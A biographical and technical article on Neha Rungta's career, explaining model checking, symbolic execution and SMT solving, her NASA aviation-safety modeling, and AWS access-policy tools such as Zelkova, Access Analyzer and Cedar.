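# Neha Rungta: from software verification at NASA Ames to automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services

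## Her career and the methods she works with

Neha Rungta is a computer scientist who specializes in automated reasoning, which uses algorithms to search for logical proofs about what a system can and cannot do. She studied at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, worked as a research scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and moved in 2017 to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Much of her work there concerns access policies, the written rules for who may do what to which cloud resource, and under what conditions. These rules now have to cover AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions through software tools as well as writing text. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try, so testing a few likely cases gives weak assurance. A proof about the rules covers every request they could apply to, which is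 why her career matters to checking AI systems.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AWS service that uses automated reasoning to enforce a company's policies on its agents and blocks tool calls that violate them. Rungta's own documented connection to agents is through Cedar, an open-source AWS language for writing access policies that a machine can analyze. In a roundtable at the company's re:Invent conference in December 2025, published as MENA TECH's *From reactive to proactive*, she presented Cedar as a single policy language for both agents and more conventional software.

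### Education and posts

Rungta went to BYU after high school in India and earned her bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees there, all in computer science, according to SiliconANGLE's *Automated reasoning versus machine learning* (2020). That article is based on a video interview sponsored by AWS, but university and conference pages support its main career facts. *Gearing Up for Google*, a profile in BYU's *Y Magazine*, dates her bachelor's degree to 2004. *Neha Rungta, Principal Engineer, Amazon Web Services*, a speaker biography from the computing association USENIX, dates her doctorate to 2009.

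Before she worked at NASA, Rungta led research as an undergraduate that improved a program the agency used (the magazine does not name it). The aim was to find system errors faster, and the results reached an audience at Ames. Her doctoral adviser was Eric Mercer, and her thesis was titled "Guided Testing for Automatic Error Discovery in Concurrent Software." Concurrent software runs several strands of work at the same time. Errors in it can depend on split-second timing, so the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next.

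SiliconANGLE also reported that she attended the "Google School of Code" as a graduate student and developed a test framework there for Java PathFinder, a NASA tool for finding errors in Java programs. The name is almost certainly a mistake for Google Summer of Code, in which Google pays people to contribute to open-source projects. The speaker's note for *Abstraction-Guided Hybrid Symbolic Execution for Testing Concurrent Systems*, a talk Rungta gave as a doctoral candidate, lists the same framework under Google Summer of Code 2008.

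After her doctorate, she joined the Robust Software Engineering group in the Intelligent Systems Division at Ames. She was there by September 2010, when a conference paper listed Ames as her affiliation. She also kept working with her old laboratory. In *Automatic Verification of Deadlock using Guided Test*, Mercer (2013) credited her with guiding a project involving four undergraduates and noted that she still worked with BYU students while at NASA. Her projects at Ames included checks on unmanned space systems and on algorithms that detect conflicts between aircraft.

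In 2017 she left for the Automated Reasoning Group at AWS. Sources differ slightly on her title in 2019. USENIX and SiliconANGLE called her a principal engineer, while *Neha Rungta, AWS*, theCUBE's listing for the interview that SiliconANGLE wrote up, gives "Principal, Applied Scientist."

The date of her promotion to director is less clear, but she had probably reached that rank by 2022. TU Wien's *Neha Rungta*, an undated biography attached to the proceedings of a 2022 conference on formal methods, gives her title as director of applied science with AWS Identity. A conference biography from October 2024 shortened the title to "Director of Science in AWS," and MENA TECH used the full title again in December 2025.

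### Honors, patents and professional service

*This year's Anita Borg Scholarship winners* (Yu and Bostrom, 2006) lists Rungta among 28 finalists for Google's Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship, an award for women studying computer science. Each finalist received $1,000. In 2007 she won the full $10,000 scholarship. The University of Virginia (2007) reported that Google chose that year's 20 winners from more than 250 applicants at 115 universities. Rungta also founded a Women in Computer Science Club at BYU.

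While at NASA, Rungta wrote the one-page *Verification column* (2016) for the July issue of *ACM SIGLOG News*, the newsletter of the ACM's special interest group on logic and computation. The bibliographic database dblp lists it just before an article by César Muñoz and colleagues on formal methods for unmanned aircraft in the national airspace, a subject close to her own work at the time. By 2019 the column had passed to Lazic (*Verification Column*, 2019).

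On 25 October 2024 Rungta gave a keynote at SPLASH, a large annual conference on programming languages and software. The talk, *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!* (2024), was about replacing the AWS authorization engine, which decides whether to allow or deny each request. Her conference profile, *Neha Rungta*, also lists two research papers there, one on Cedar and one on automatically removing excess permissions from access policies. Rungta is also one of the 38 authors of a paper on the new engine, Chakarov, Geldenhuys, Heck and colleagues' *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (2025). The program of the International Conference on Software Engineering the following spring labels it "Award Winner" but does not specify the award.

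Her patents are harder to count with confidence. The page *Neha Rungta* on Patent Leaderboard, a site that tracks US patents, credits her with 36 up to 30 September 2025, all with Amazon, but this is not a patent office figure. The earliest, from April 2020, covers a service that monitors security policies. Several other early patents concern the logic solvers described below, including one for a service that runs them and one for a way to strip sensitive data from a problem before a solver receives it. Patent Leaderboard lists six patents from 2025, including one on analyzing authorization policies and one on refining them automatically. These patents are decent evidence of what she was working on and with whom, but they reveal little about her individual share because they name co-inventors. A patent also does not establish that a method works well in use.

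### The methods, on one small program

Her work relies on model checking, symbolic execution and SMT solving. A short program can show how they fit together. The program has two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, and both use the same whole number, d.

```
d = 5

Thread A, with input x:
    if x > 10:
        d = x - 12

Thread B:
    print 100 / d
```

The program crashes if x is 12 and thread A finishes before thread B divides, because d is then 0. Every other input is harmless, and so is 12 if thread B goes first. A tester who drew x at random from the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer would almost never hit this bug. Even one who did might fail to reproduce it, because the computer's scheduler controls which thread runs next.

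Model checking means systematically exploring the states a program can reach to find one that breaks a stated property. Here the property is that thread B never divides by zero, and a state consists of the values of x and d and how far each thread has got. Suppose x is 12. Thread A then has two steps, the test and the assignment, and thread B has one. If B divides before the test, or between the test and the assignment, the program prints 20. If B divides after the assignment, the program crashes, and the model checker reports that order of steps so a programmer can replay it. Java PathFinder does this by running the program on a special version of the Java virtual machine (the software that executes Java code) that stores states and can back up to try a different choice.

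Model checking is difficult because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. Two threads of m and n steps can interleave in (m + n)!/(m! × n!) ways. That is 3 for this program, 184,756 for two threads of ten steps each, and about 138 billion for two threads of twenty. Model checkers avoid much of this work by recognizing states they have already visited, but large programs still have too many states to check. Rungta, Mercer and Visser write in *Efficient Testing of Concurrent Programs with Abstraction-Guided Symbolic Execution* that exhaustive techniques such as model checking are "insufficient to detect errors in concurrent programs." In her doctoral research, Rungta looked for ways to steer the search toward suspicious parts of a program first. A model checker that runs a program on specific inputs is also limited to those inputs, whether or not the program has threads. With x set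 to 3, it will correctly find no error in this program, but that result doesn't show whether there is an error when x is 12.

Symbolic execution handles the inputs by running a program on symbols instead of concrete values, so that one run stands for many. Here the input is X, a symbol with no fixed value. The run splits at the test in thread A, and each branch records the condition for taking it, called a path condition. One branch has the condition X > 10 and the other X ≤ 10. On the branch where X > 10, the assignment stores the expression X − 12 itself in d. When thread B then divides by d, the tool has to check whether the divisor can be zero, which means checking whether some X satisfies both X > 10 and X − 12 = 0. Both branches and every order of the threads give only five cases to examine, which together cover all 4.3 billion inputs.

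Symbolic PathFinder, an extension of Java PathFinder, combines the two techniques. Păsăreanu and Rungta (2010) explained in *Symbolic PathFinder* that the tool replaces the ordinary meaning of each Java instruction with a symbolic one, while the underlying model checker explores the orders in which threads can run. At each branch, the tool passes the path condition to a solver and backs out of the branch if no input can satisfy it. To save work, it can also run a program on ordinary values until it reaches a suspicious state, then switch to symbols from there. On a standard Java library class, it found two deadlocks (threads stuck waiting for each other) and a race condition (a result that depends on which thread gets there first), each in under eight seconds.

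Păsăreanu and Rungta acknowledged that the tool misses errors beyond a maximum depth, which the user sets because loops and recursion can produce endless paths. They also wrote that it scaled poorly because its search was exhaustive and solving the constraints took a lot of computation.

The solver at the bottom of all this is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be made true. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories," the theories being bodies of rules for particular kinds of data, such as arithmetic. For the small program, the value of d once thread A has finished, together with the suspicion that it is zero, makes this formula:

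((x > 10 and d = x − 12) or (x ≤ 10 and d = 5)) and d = 0

One part of a typical solver handles "and," "or" and "not," and picks a combination of the small statements that would make the whole formula true. Another part does the arithmetic and checks whether the chosen statements can all be true together. The solver might start with x ≤ 10 and d = 5. That contradicts d = 0, so the solver rules the combination out and tries x > 10 and d = x − 12. Now d = 0 forces x = 12, which is greater than 10, so the solver reports that the formula is satisfiable and returns x = 12. A programmer can use this value directly as a test case.

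If the program has a 7 in place of the 12, one alternative requires both x = 7 and x > 10, and the other fails as before, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This is a much stronger result than a long run of passed tests because it rules out every value of x, including those nobody would have thought to try.

The same method applies to access policies. The unknowns are the parts of a request (who is asking, for what action, on which resource), and the formula describes a request that the policy allows even though it comes from outside the customer's account. Values that satisfy the formula give a concrete example of outside access, and if no such values exist, the policy allows none. TU Wien's biography says that two AWS services Rungta launched, Amazon S3 Block Public Access and IAM Access Analyzer, use SMT solving. The method doesn't need a record of past behavior.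 As Rungta told SiliconANGLE about Access Analyzer, "It just looks at your configurations [and] your policies."

The broader goal is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precise written specification. The small program meets the specification "thread B never divides by zero" when it contains a 7, but not when it contains a 12. Tools now do this for production code. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes such verification for key components of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine. Verus checks code written in the programming language Rust against a mathematical specification of what the code should do.

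A proof of this kind is only as good as the specification. The example doesn't establish that anyone wanted 100 divided by d, and a formula that misdescribed the program would yield a valid proof about the wrong thing. Because of this risk, Chakarov and colleagues tested the AWS authorization engine heavily even though they had verified it. Before deployment, they compared its behavior against 10^15 samples from production to make sure that the specification matched what the system did.

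## Research on program errors and aviation safety

In her doctoral work, Rungta and her adviser, Eric Mercer, used warnings from static analysis to guide model checking toward possible errors in concurrent programs. Static analysis examines source code without running it. It can handle large programs but warns of many errors that can never happen, so someone has to work out by hand whether any combination of inputs and thread timing could trigger each one. Model checking reports only real errors, but the number of possible thread orders grows so quickly that the search runs out of time or memory on larger programs.

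### Steering the search toward a suspected error

In *Generating Counter-examples through Randomized Guided Search* (2007), Rungta and Mercer had already set aside exhaustive proof to concentrate on finding bugs. Their search ranked program states with a heuristic, a rule of thumb for which state looks most promising, and broke ties at random so that many computers could each try a different route. The results depended heavily on the choice of heuristic. One that favored certain threads found the error in a small program called TwoStage in 73% of trials, against 41% for a random search. Another, which favored states with many blocked threads, found no error in a version of a program called Piper, where the random search succeeded 96% of the time.

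In *A Meta Heuristic for Effectively Detecting Concurrency Errors*, presented at the Haifa Verification Conference in 2008, Rungta and Mercer used the static warning itself as the clue. Their main example uses Java's Vector class, a list that locks itself while a thread works on it. Two threads share two such lists, L1 and L2, and each thread may add an item to L2 and then check whether L1 equals L2. The comparison steps through both lists but locks only L1. Jlint, a static analysis tool, warned that these steps were unprotected, but a programmer might well have dismissed the warning because Vector is supposed to handle the locking.

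To test the warning, a person writes down a few places in the code that a faulty run would have to pass through, in order:

1. A thread starts stepping through L2.
2. It checks that L2 has another item.
3. A thread adds an item to L2.
4. A thread fetches the next item from L2.

The person doesn't have to specify which thread should be at each place. Java PathFinder runs the program, and at every step the search picks which thread moves next. It ranks the possible next states by how many of the listed places the run has already passed. If several tie, it picks the one with the shortest estimated distance through the code to the next place on the list. When a run reaches a dead end, the search returns to a saved state and tries other choices. It picks at random how far back along the list to go, which helps it avoid getting stuck in one unpromising area.

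For the Vector program, this produced a complete run in which one thread changed L2 while another was still reading it. As far as Rungta and Mercer knew, nobody had previously reported this race condition in version 1.4 of the Java library. They called it a library bug because the program used the library as documented, but acknowledged that one could blame the program, since comparing L2 with L1 would have avoided the error.

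They tested the method on six Java programs. Three were benchmarks of 38 to 52 lines, and three used the Java library, which brought them to more than 7,000 lines each. Each method had 100 trials of up to an hour, run on a cluster of 618 machines. The baseline was a depth-first search that chose its next step at random. They ran the guided search with three tie-breakers: the distance estimate, a random value and a preference for certain threads. The table gives the share of trials that found the error, using the largest version of each program with a reported share. AbsList is the Vector program described above.

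| Program | Threads | Random search | Guided, distance estimate | Guided, random ties | Guided, preferred threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStage | 12 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 12 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wronglock | 22 | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AbsList | 10 | 0% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Deadlock | 12 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AryList | 12 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

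The distance estimate also often greatly reduced the number of states searched. In a nine-thread version of TwoStage, the search explored an average of 213 states before it reached the error, compared with 130,839 with random ties and about 2.2 million with preferred threads. In a larger version of AbsList, it found the error after 1,382 states in every trial, while the search with random ties found it in only one of 100 trials, after almost 10.5 million states. The advantage was small in two other programs, Wronglock and AryList, where most of the reduction came from the list of locations. Wronglock took an average of 21,391 states with the distance estimate and 24,479 with random ties, and AryList took 14,044 and 15,972.

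This is strong evidence that the method can find errors in hard cases, but it doesn't show how often the method would help with ordinary code. Rungta and Mercer picked the three benchmarks partly because they could add threads to them until the random search failed. They wrote the lists of locations by hand. Two or three locations were enough for most of the programs, but the Vector race needed at least five, and someone who didn't know the code well might not find the right ones. The method also varied only the thread timing, so it couldn't search for an input that would trigger an error.

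### Adding input data

Rungta's next project with Mercer, abstraction-guided symbolic execution, dealt with both the handwritten lists and the fixed inputs. Willem Visser, who had helped develop Java PathFinder, joined them. The user supplies only the suspicious locations, usually from a static warning. The tool works backward from these locations to find the branches that decide whether the program reaches them, the assignments that affect those branches, and the procedure calls and locks along the way. Together these form a rough sketch of the program, the "abstraction" in the name. Symbolic execution then tries to follow a path through the sketch, using the same two-level ranking to choose between threads.

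Sometimes the sketch leaves out something important, and the tool has to correct it. In the paper's example, thread A throws an exception if a shared number e is greater than 9, and e starts at 1. Thread B sets e to 11, but only if its input x is greater than 18. The tool's first sketch contains only thread A's steps leading to the exception. When the run reaches thread A's test, e is still 1, so the run can't reach the exception.

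The tool then searches the whole program for places that change e and finds one in thread B. It puts B's steps ahead of A's in the path and adds the point where B releases its lock on the shared object, since A could not proceed otherwise. The search restarts from the beginning and reaches the exception under the condition x > 18. An input of 19 will therefore reproduce the error if B runs first.

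The researchers tried this on five programs, and each successful search took about a second or less. One search found a deadlock in the Vector library after examining only 37 states. Exhaustive symbolic execution failed to find the errors within an hour. Most of the programs needed one or two corrections to the sketch, but Airline needed as many as 20 because its error depended on a counter that different threads changed.

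Two existing testing tools also missed the errors, although neither had to deal with varying inputs. ConTest, which disturbs thread timing at random, found nothing in 1,000 trials. Chess, which explores thread schedules systematically, found nothing in an hour when limited to two forced switches between threads. (The researchers had to rewrite the programs in C# for Chess.)

The reported times make the new method look somewhat faster than it was. Each program had between 3 and 17 sets of candidate paths. The researchers ran searches of these sets in parallel on different machines, stopped when one succeeded, and reported the time for that one. On a single machine, an unlucky choice of set could have used up much of the time limit before the search tried the right one.

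When either version of the search reports an error, the error is real, because the tool has produced a run that leads to it. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the program has no errors. It may have hit its time limit, followed the wrong locations or thrown away the state that led to the error. The 2008 version kept at most 100,000 states to return to. In their 2007 slides, Rungta and Mercer acknowledged that such a limit could discard the bug, but explained that the search would otherwise run out of memory in 10 to 30 minutes. In the later paper, Rungta, Mercer and Visser left for future work the question of how likely a suspected error is when the search fails to reach it.

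### Analyzing only what a change affects

At NASA, Rungta also worked on analyzing programs that keep changing. Running symbolic execution on every new version repeats much of the work done on the previous one. To reduce this repetition, she, Suzette Person, Guowei Yang and Sarfraz Khurshid proposed *Directed Incremental Symbolic Execution* (DiSE) in 2011, which analyzes the differences between two related versions of a program. Rungta and Mercer had thanked Person in their 2007 slides, when Person was at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. Person later worked at NASA's Langley Research Center.

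DiSE estimates which other parts of the code the changed lines could influence by using program slicing, which traces how values and decisions in one place affect those in another. Symbolic execution then concentrates on the affected parts and produces a set of path conditions, each describing a group of inputs for which the change may alter what the program does. A tester can use these to decide which cases to run again.

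For a procedure with ten independent yes-or-no branches, full symbolic execution may have to follow 2^10 = 1,024 paths. If the change can affect only two of the branches, there are just four combinations to examine, and each needs only one path through the other eight branches. If the changed value feeds into all ten branches, the method saves nothing and the slicing is extra work. This kind of analysis can also miss an old bug that the change doesn't affect.

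In *A Change Impact Analysis to Characterize Evolving Program Behaviors*, Rungta, Person and Branchaud describe DiSE as intraprocedural, meaning it traces effects within one procedure at a time. This seriously limits its use on large programs, where a small change in one procedure often matters because of what another procedure does with the result. The four original researchers also wrote a 42-page journal article on the method, *Directed Incremental Symbolic Execution* (Yang, Person and colleagues, 2014).

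### Pilots, controllers and automation

Rungta's aviation work at NASA dealt with failures that involve people as well as software. The United States was planning to automate more of its air traffic system, and her team wanted to find dangerous interactions early in the design, when they are easier to fix. Studies with real controllers and pilots are expensive and can cover only a few situations. Simulations are cheaper, but each run covers only one sequence of events.

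Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. The NASA Safety Center's *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012) lists among the immediate causes failures to recognize that the airspeed readings were unreliable and that the aircraft was approaching a stall or had fully stalled. A model that tracked only the true state of the aircraft would miss these failures, because the pilots acted on what they believed was happening.

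Rungta presented an approach to modeling the accident in *Ensuring Aviation Safety*, a talk at Imperial College London. She also covered fuel-saving descents and go-arounds, which are more routine. In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing and tries again. The accident also features in *A synergistic and extensible framework for multi-agent system verification* (2013), which she wrote with Josie Hunter, Franco Raimondi and Richard Stocker. Their framework feeds a model of interacting people and machines into a search engine such as Java PathFinder, which builds a graph of the states the model can reach. Each point in the graph records the facts and what each participant believes. Other tools can then check the graph, including PRISM, which calculates probabilities.

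The team wrote its models in Brahms, a language for simulating how people and equipment work together. The pilot in charge of Flight 447 had wrong assumptions about the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose. A Brahms model can store the true pitch as a fact and a different pitch as the pilot's belief, which the simulated pilot then acts on. The model can also assign a probability to a change in the fact or the belief. The team could therefore study when a mistaken belief leads to an accident and when the pilot has time to recover.

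In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues applied the approach in detail to another accident, the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on July 1, 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing paths. Both carried TCAS, an automated system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft about 48 seconds before a predicted collision and tells them to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Just before that, the air traffic controller had told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided.

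The Brahms model included the pilots, the aircraft, TCAS and the time each task took. It also included the conditions in Zurich, where the controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, maintenance had degraded the radar and cut off the phones, and a late flight into Friedrichshafen needed attention. William Clancey, Linde, Seah and Shafto (2013) described the model in a technical report and thanked Rungta, Guillaume Brat and Joseph Coughlan for helping to frame and focus the work. Rungta probably led the paper on checking the model, since her name comes first and the others follow in alphabetical order. In *Using Java Pathfinder to Reason about Agent Systems*, Raimondi (2015) also singled her out among his collaborators on this research, who by then included Mercer.

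The researchers first ran ten simulations with random variations in timing. They counted a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a collision. In three runs, the controller intervened before the first TCAS warning, so TCAS took the Tupolev's descent into account and told the Boeing to climb. In two runs, the controller intervened about 10 seconds after the TCAS instruction, by which time the Boeing was descending. The Tupolev was still flying level, and the planes passed more than 600 feet apart. In the other five runs, the controller intervened between the warning and the instruction, a window of about 13 seconds. Two of those runs ended in a collision, and two more came close to one.

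Ten random runs cover very few of the possible timings, so Rungta and colleagues adapted the simulator to explore the timings systematically. A single run took about 15 minutes, and they estimated that covering all the timings would take a few weeks, so they tried only the shortest, median and longest duration for each activity. About a third of those runs ended in a collision.

In the real accident, the controller finished handing over the late flight before the first TCAS warning. In the simulations, the controller always finished after the TCAS instruction. The systematic search found runs with the real order of events. Some ended in a collision, but in others the controller resolved the conflict in time, so the late flight could make matters worse without making a collision inevitable. The researchers also blamed the wider organization, since nobody was supervising the night shift or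 had told the controller which systems were out of action.

These results don't give the probability of another accident. The team had set up the model to recreate the collision, and the one-third figure is a share of selected timing combinations, unweighted by how likely each one is. The search was also coarse. It tried three durations per activity, though some activities could vary by a few hundred seconds and, in two of the simulations, a delay of four or five seconds was enough to avoid a collision. It could easily have missed both collisions and narrow escapes.

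The model also simplified human behavior. When the controller intervened late, the simulated Tupolev pilots ignored TCAS and flew level, but the researchers acknowledged that they didn't know what the real crew would have done. Brahms could represent uncertain beliefs, but every change of belief in this model happened with certainty. The simulated descents also followed data from the accident, so their match with the real flight paths is weak evidence that the model would predict a different crew's actions.

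A model like this is more useful for comparing arrangements its builders thought to include, such as a second controller on duty or working phones, to see whether the collisions stop. They can't expect it to reveal a cause that nobody put in. By 2016 Rungta's team had moved on to routine traffic at New York's LaGuardia Airport, modeling about an hour and a half of flights with 130 to 150 aircraft and eight controllers so that airspace designers could compare new procedures before using them.

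## Access-control systems in use at AWS

At AWS, Rungta moved from analyzing programs to analyzing access policies, which are much easier for a solver to handle. AWS's policy language has no loops or arithmetic, so a tool can translate a whole policy into one formula. Her earlier tools could miss errors, but a solver can usually determine whether a property of a policy holds for every possible request.

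### How a policy becomes a formula

An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain requests. A request succeeds if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. If A1, A2 and so on stand for the allow statements, and D1, D2 and so on for the deny statements, the whole policy P is this formula:

P = (A1 or A2 or ...) and not (D1 or D2 or ...)

Suppose a company with the AWS account number 111 keeps files in a bucket, AWS's term for a storage container, called "reports." Its policy P has two statements:

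- Allow anyone to read any file in reports/.
- Deny every account except 111 permission to read files in reports/payroll/.

The company wants to be sure that no outside account can read anything. It can write this limit as a second policy, Q, which allows requests from account 111 and no others. P is no more permissive than Q exactly when nothing can satisfy "P and not Q." In this case "P and not Q" is:

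(action = read and file starts with "reports/")
and not (account ≠ 111 and action = read and file starts with "reports/payroll/")
and account ≠ 111

The solver has to find a read request from an outside account for a file in reports/ but not in reports/payroll/. It might return account 222 reading reports/summary.pdf, which Q forbids but P allows, because P protects only the payroll files in reports/ from outside accounts.

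If the company extends the deny statement to all of reports/, satisfying the formula would require a file whose name both starts with "reports/" and does not. The solver finds that no request satisfies it, which proves that P no longer lets any outside account read the bucket. AWS has 10^12 possible account numbers, too many to check one at a time.

### Zelkova and the check for public buckets

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, the AWS engine that makes these comparisons. Zelkova can report that one policy is less permissive than another, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. It also has ready-made checks, such as whether anyone in the world can write to a bucket. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle.

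Before Zelkova, some customers scanned the text of their policies for danger signs, such as a wildcard where a user's name should be. Such scans can flag safe policies and miss unsafe ones because the effect of a statement depends on the others and on the exact meaning of each condition. Backes and colleagues gave the example of a message queue whose policy seems to accept messages from only one source. The policy uses an operator that tests the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly marks the policy as open to the world.

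Text patterns are the hardest part of the translation. In an AWS policy, an asterisk stands for any sequence of characters, so "ab\*bc" matches text that starts with "ab" and ends with a separate "bc." Checking only the start and end would wrongly accept "abc," where the two parts share a "b," so Zelkova has to add a condition to exclude it. Patterns with more than two asterisks need a more complex encoding. In the worst case, these problems are PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly on every input.

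Most real policies are much easier than that. On a million randomly selected policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. In a separate sample of two million checks, the general-purpose solver Z3 finished first about 96% of the time. Z3Automata, which AWS built for difficult patterns, did so only 525 times, but often on problems the other solvers never finished.

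The solver computed an offending request, such as account 222 reading summary.pdf, but the 2018 version did not show it to customers. The team left that for future work.

Amazon S3 Block Public Access applies this kind of analysis to S3, AWS's file storage service, and blocks access that a policy grants to the general public. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) explained in *Block Public Access* that calling a solver for each of the millions of requests S3 receives every second would be too slow. The tool therefore reduces each policy to the part that concerns untrusted users. The text of that smaller policy is usually enough to show that it grants them no access, so the tool can skip the solver.

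The tool decides who is untrusted by inferring from the policy whom the owner trusts. AWS gives the example of a policy that allows everyone in and then denies everyone outside one named organization. The tool infers that the owner trusts that organization and does not classify the policy as public. The feature has been on by default for buckets created since April 28, 2023, according to *ACCT.08*, a page of AWS security guidance. The default probably helps more people than the analysis alone would, since the owners most likely to leave a bucket open by mistake are unlikely to look for a setting that prevents it.

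### Access Analyzer: reporting who has access

Zelkova can compare a policy with a limit that someone supplies. Rungta wrote in 2022 that this did not scale, because most customers would not write a specification and those who did got only a yes-or-no answer. IAM is AWS's system for managing identities and permissions. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched on December 2, 2019, lists who has access so the customer can decide whether each entry is acceptable. Access Analyzer treats the customer's own account, or group of accounts, as trusted and reports access from outside.

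Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explained the method with a policy about two private networks, A and B, and two organizations, 1 and 2. The policy allows requests from either network and from organization 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. Access Analyzer starts with the broadest possible description of who has access and narrows it only when necessary:

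1. It starts with "anyone" and asks Zelkova whether the policy allows some request that none of the narrower descriptions would cover. There is none, so "anyone" is too broad.
2. It tries network A, network B, organization 1 and organization 2 separately. Network A and organization 2 pass the same test, so both go on the list. The other two are still too broad.
3. It tries the one combination left that the list doesn't already cover, network B together with organization 1. The policy allows this, so it goes on the list too.

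This takes six queries and produces three findings, whereas checking every combination would take nine queries and produce five findings for the customer to read.

The list covers everyone who has access, but it can also include some who don't. For example, the finding "Organization 2" includes requests from network B, which the policy denies. Rungta explained that exact findings would need exceptions, which would make them harder to judge. Erring this way is sensible in a security tool, because an overly broad finding wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missing one could leave data exposed.

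The researchers tested the method on 165 of the more complex policies from a random sample of 1,387 in use. Each finding took less than 0.43 seconds on average for every policy but one, which averaged about 2.3 seconds. For 64% of the policies, the list was at most a fifth as long as the set of all possible findings. These figures don't measure whether customers read the lists, or how often customers correctly spot access they never meant to grant.

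Access Analyzer can't decide for customers whether access is intended, because the same access may be a mistake at one company and essential at another. "It's not passing judgment," Rungta told SiliconANGLE. Customers can archive a finding if they intended the access, or follow a link to the policy and change it. Access Analyzer then runs again and marks the finding as resolved if the access is gone.

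SiliconANGLE called Rungta a key member of the team that created Access Analyzer. It is harder to tell who did what from the research papers, which list their authors alphabetically. The Zelkova paper has nine authors, the Block Public Access paper 14 and the Access Analyzer paper 18. Byron Cook, Andrew Gacek and Carsten Varming co-authored all three with her, and Ranjit Jhala, Dan Peebles and Cole Schlesinger co-authored the two later ones.

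### A billion queries a day

By 2022 Zelkova was generating a billion solver queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier. In an invited paper she wrote alone, Rungta attributed this volume to one-click activation, a new analysis whenever a policy changes, and regular re-checks of every policy.

At this scale, a slow answer can do as much harm as a wrong one. When a query times out, the analysis has to treat the bucket as public because it has not proved otherwise. Block Public Access may then lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing. Rungta gave the example of a smart lock that relies on a bucket, where a timeout could keep someone out of their home.

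This made it hard to upgrade the solvers. The team had planned to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, and compared them on about 15,000 queries with a limit of 30 seconds. cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. After the team fixed a problem that caused some of the timeouts, CVC4 was still about twice as fast on many easier queries.

AWS kept CVC4 when it added cvc5, so four solvers, including two versions of Z3, raced on each query. This requires extra maintenance, since a bug in an old solver still needs fixing. More recently, cvc5 alone has handled about a billion calls a day across AWS, according to NWQuantum's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

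Taking the first answer also means trusting whichever solver finishes first. If it returns a request, another program can easily check that the policy allows it. If it reports that no such request exists, there is nothing to check unless the solver also produces a proof. Customers rely on these "no" answers for security, so this was a real gap in 2022. Rungta wanted all SMT solvers to produce such proofs, but acknowledged that generating and checking them would take time the system could barely spare.

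### Cedar: a language designed for proof

Zelkova analyzes a policy language that AWS had already built, but with Cedar the team could design the language and its analysis together. Developers write permissions as Cedar policies, and the application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which returns a decision to allow or deny it. Amazon Verified Permissions and AWS Verified Access both use Cedar, according to *Cedar*, a talk announcement from Imperial College London.

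*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) uses a to-do list application as its running example. One policy allows any user to create a list or see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Like AWS's older language, the Cedar language denies a request unless a policy permits it, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.

A developer might merge these two policies into one and accidentally stop interns from seeing their own lists as well. Cedar can translate the old and new versions into formulas and use a solver to find a request that one version allows and the other denies. In this example, the solver finds a request from an intern named Aaron to see his lists. The designers left out features that would make such questions undecidable, so in principle a solver can always answer them. On the paper's example policies, translating and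 solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar's speed with that of two other open-source systems, OpenFGA and Rego, on three sample applications. Averaged over the sizes they tested, Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego in median time. The table shows median times in microseconds (millionths of a second) for an application modeled on Google Drive, as the number of users, groups, documents and folders grows from 5 of each to 50.

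| System | 5 of each | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 |

These figures cover only the decision itself, with all the data already in memory. The difference would be much smaller in an application that has to fetch data from a disk or over a network. OpenFGA's developers had also told the team that its in-memory storage was mainly for debugging and not optimized. Rego had to work out indirect group membership inside the policy. Calculating it in advance would have made Rego scale much better but moved part of the permission logic into the application. Cedar is probably faster for this kind of policy, but the ratios depend heavily on the setup, and Cedar's own developers ran the test.

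*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team checked the engine. They wrote a simple model of it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and a separate production version in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the corresponding Rust code plus the parser, which reads the text of a policy. The team proved that the model always denies a request if a matching policy forbids it, and that the order of the policies never changes the decision. The hardest proof concerned the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before use, and showed that a policy it accepts will never fail because of a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.

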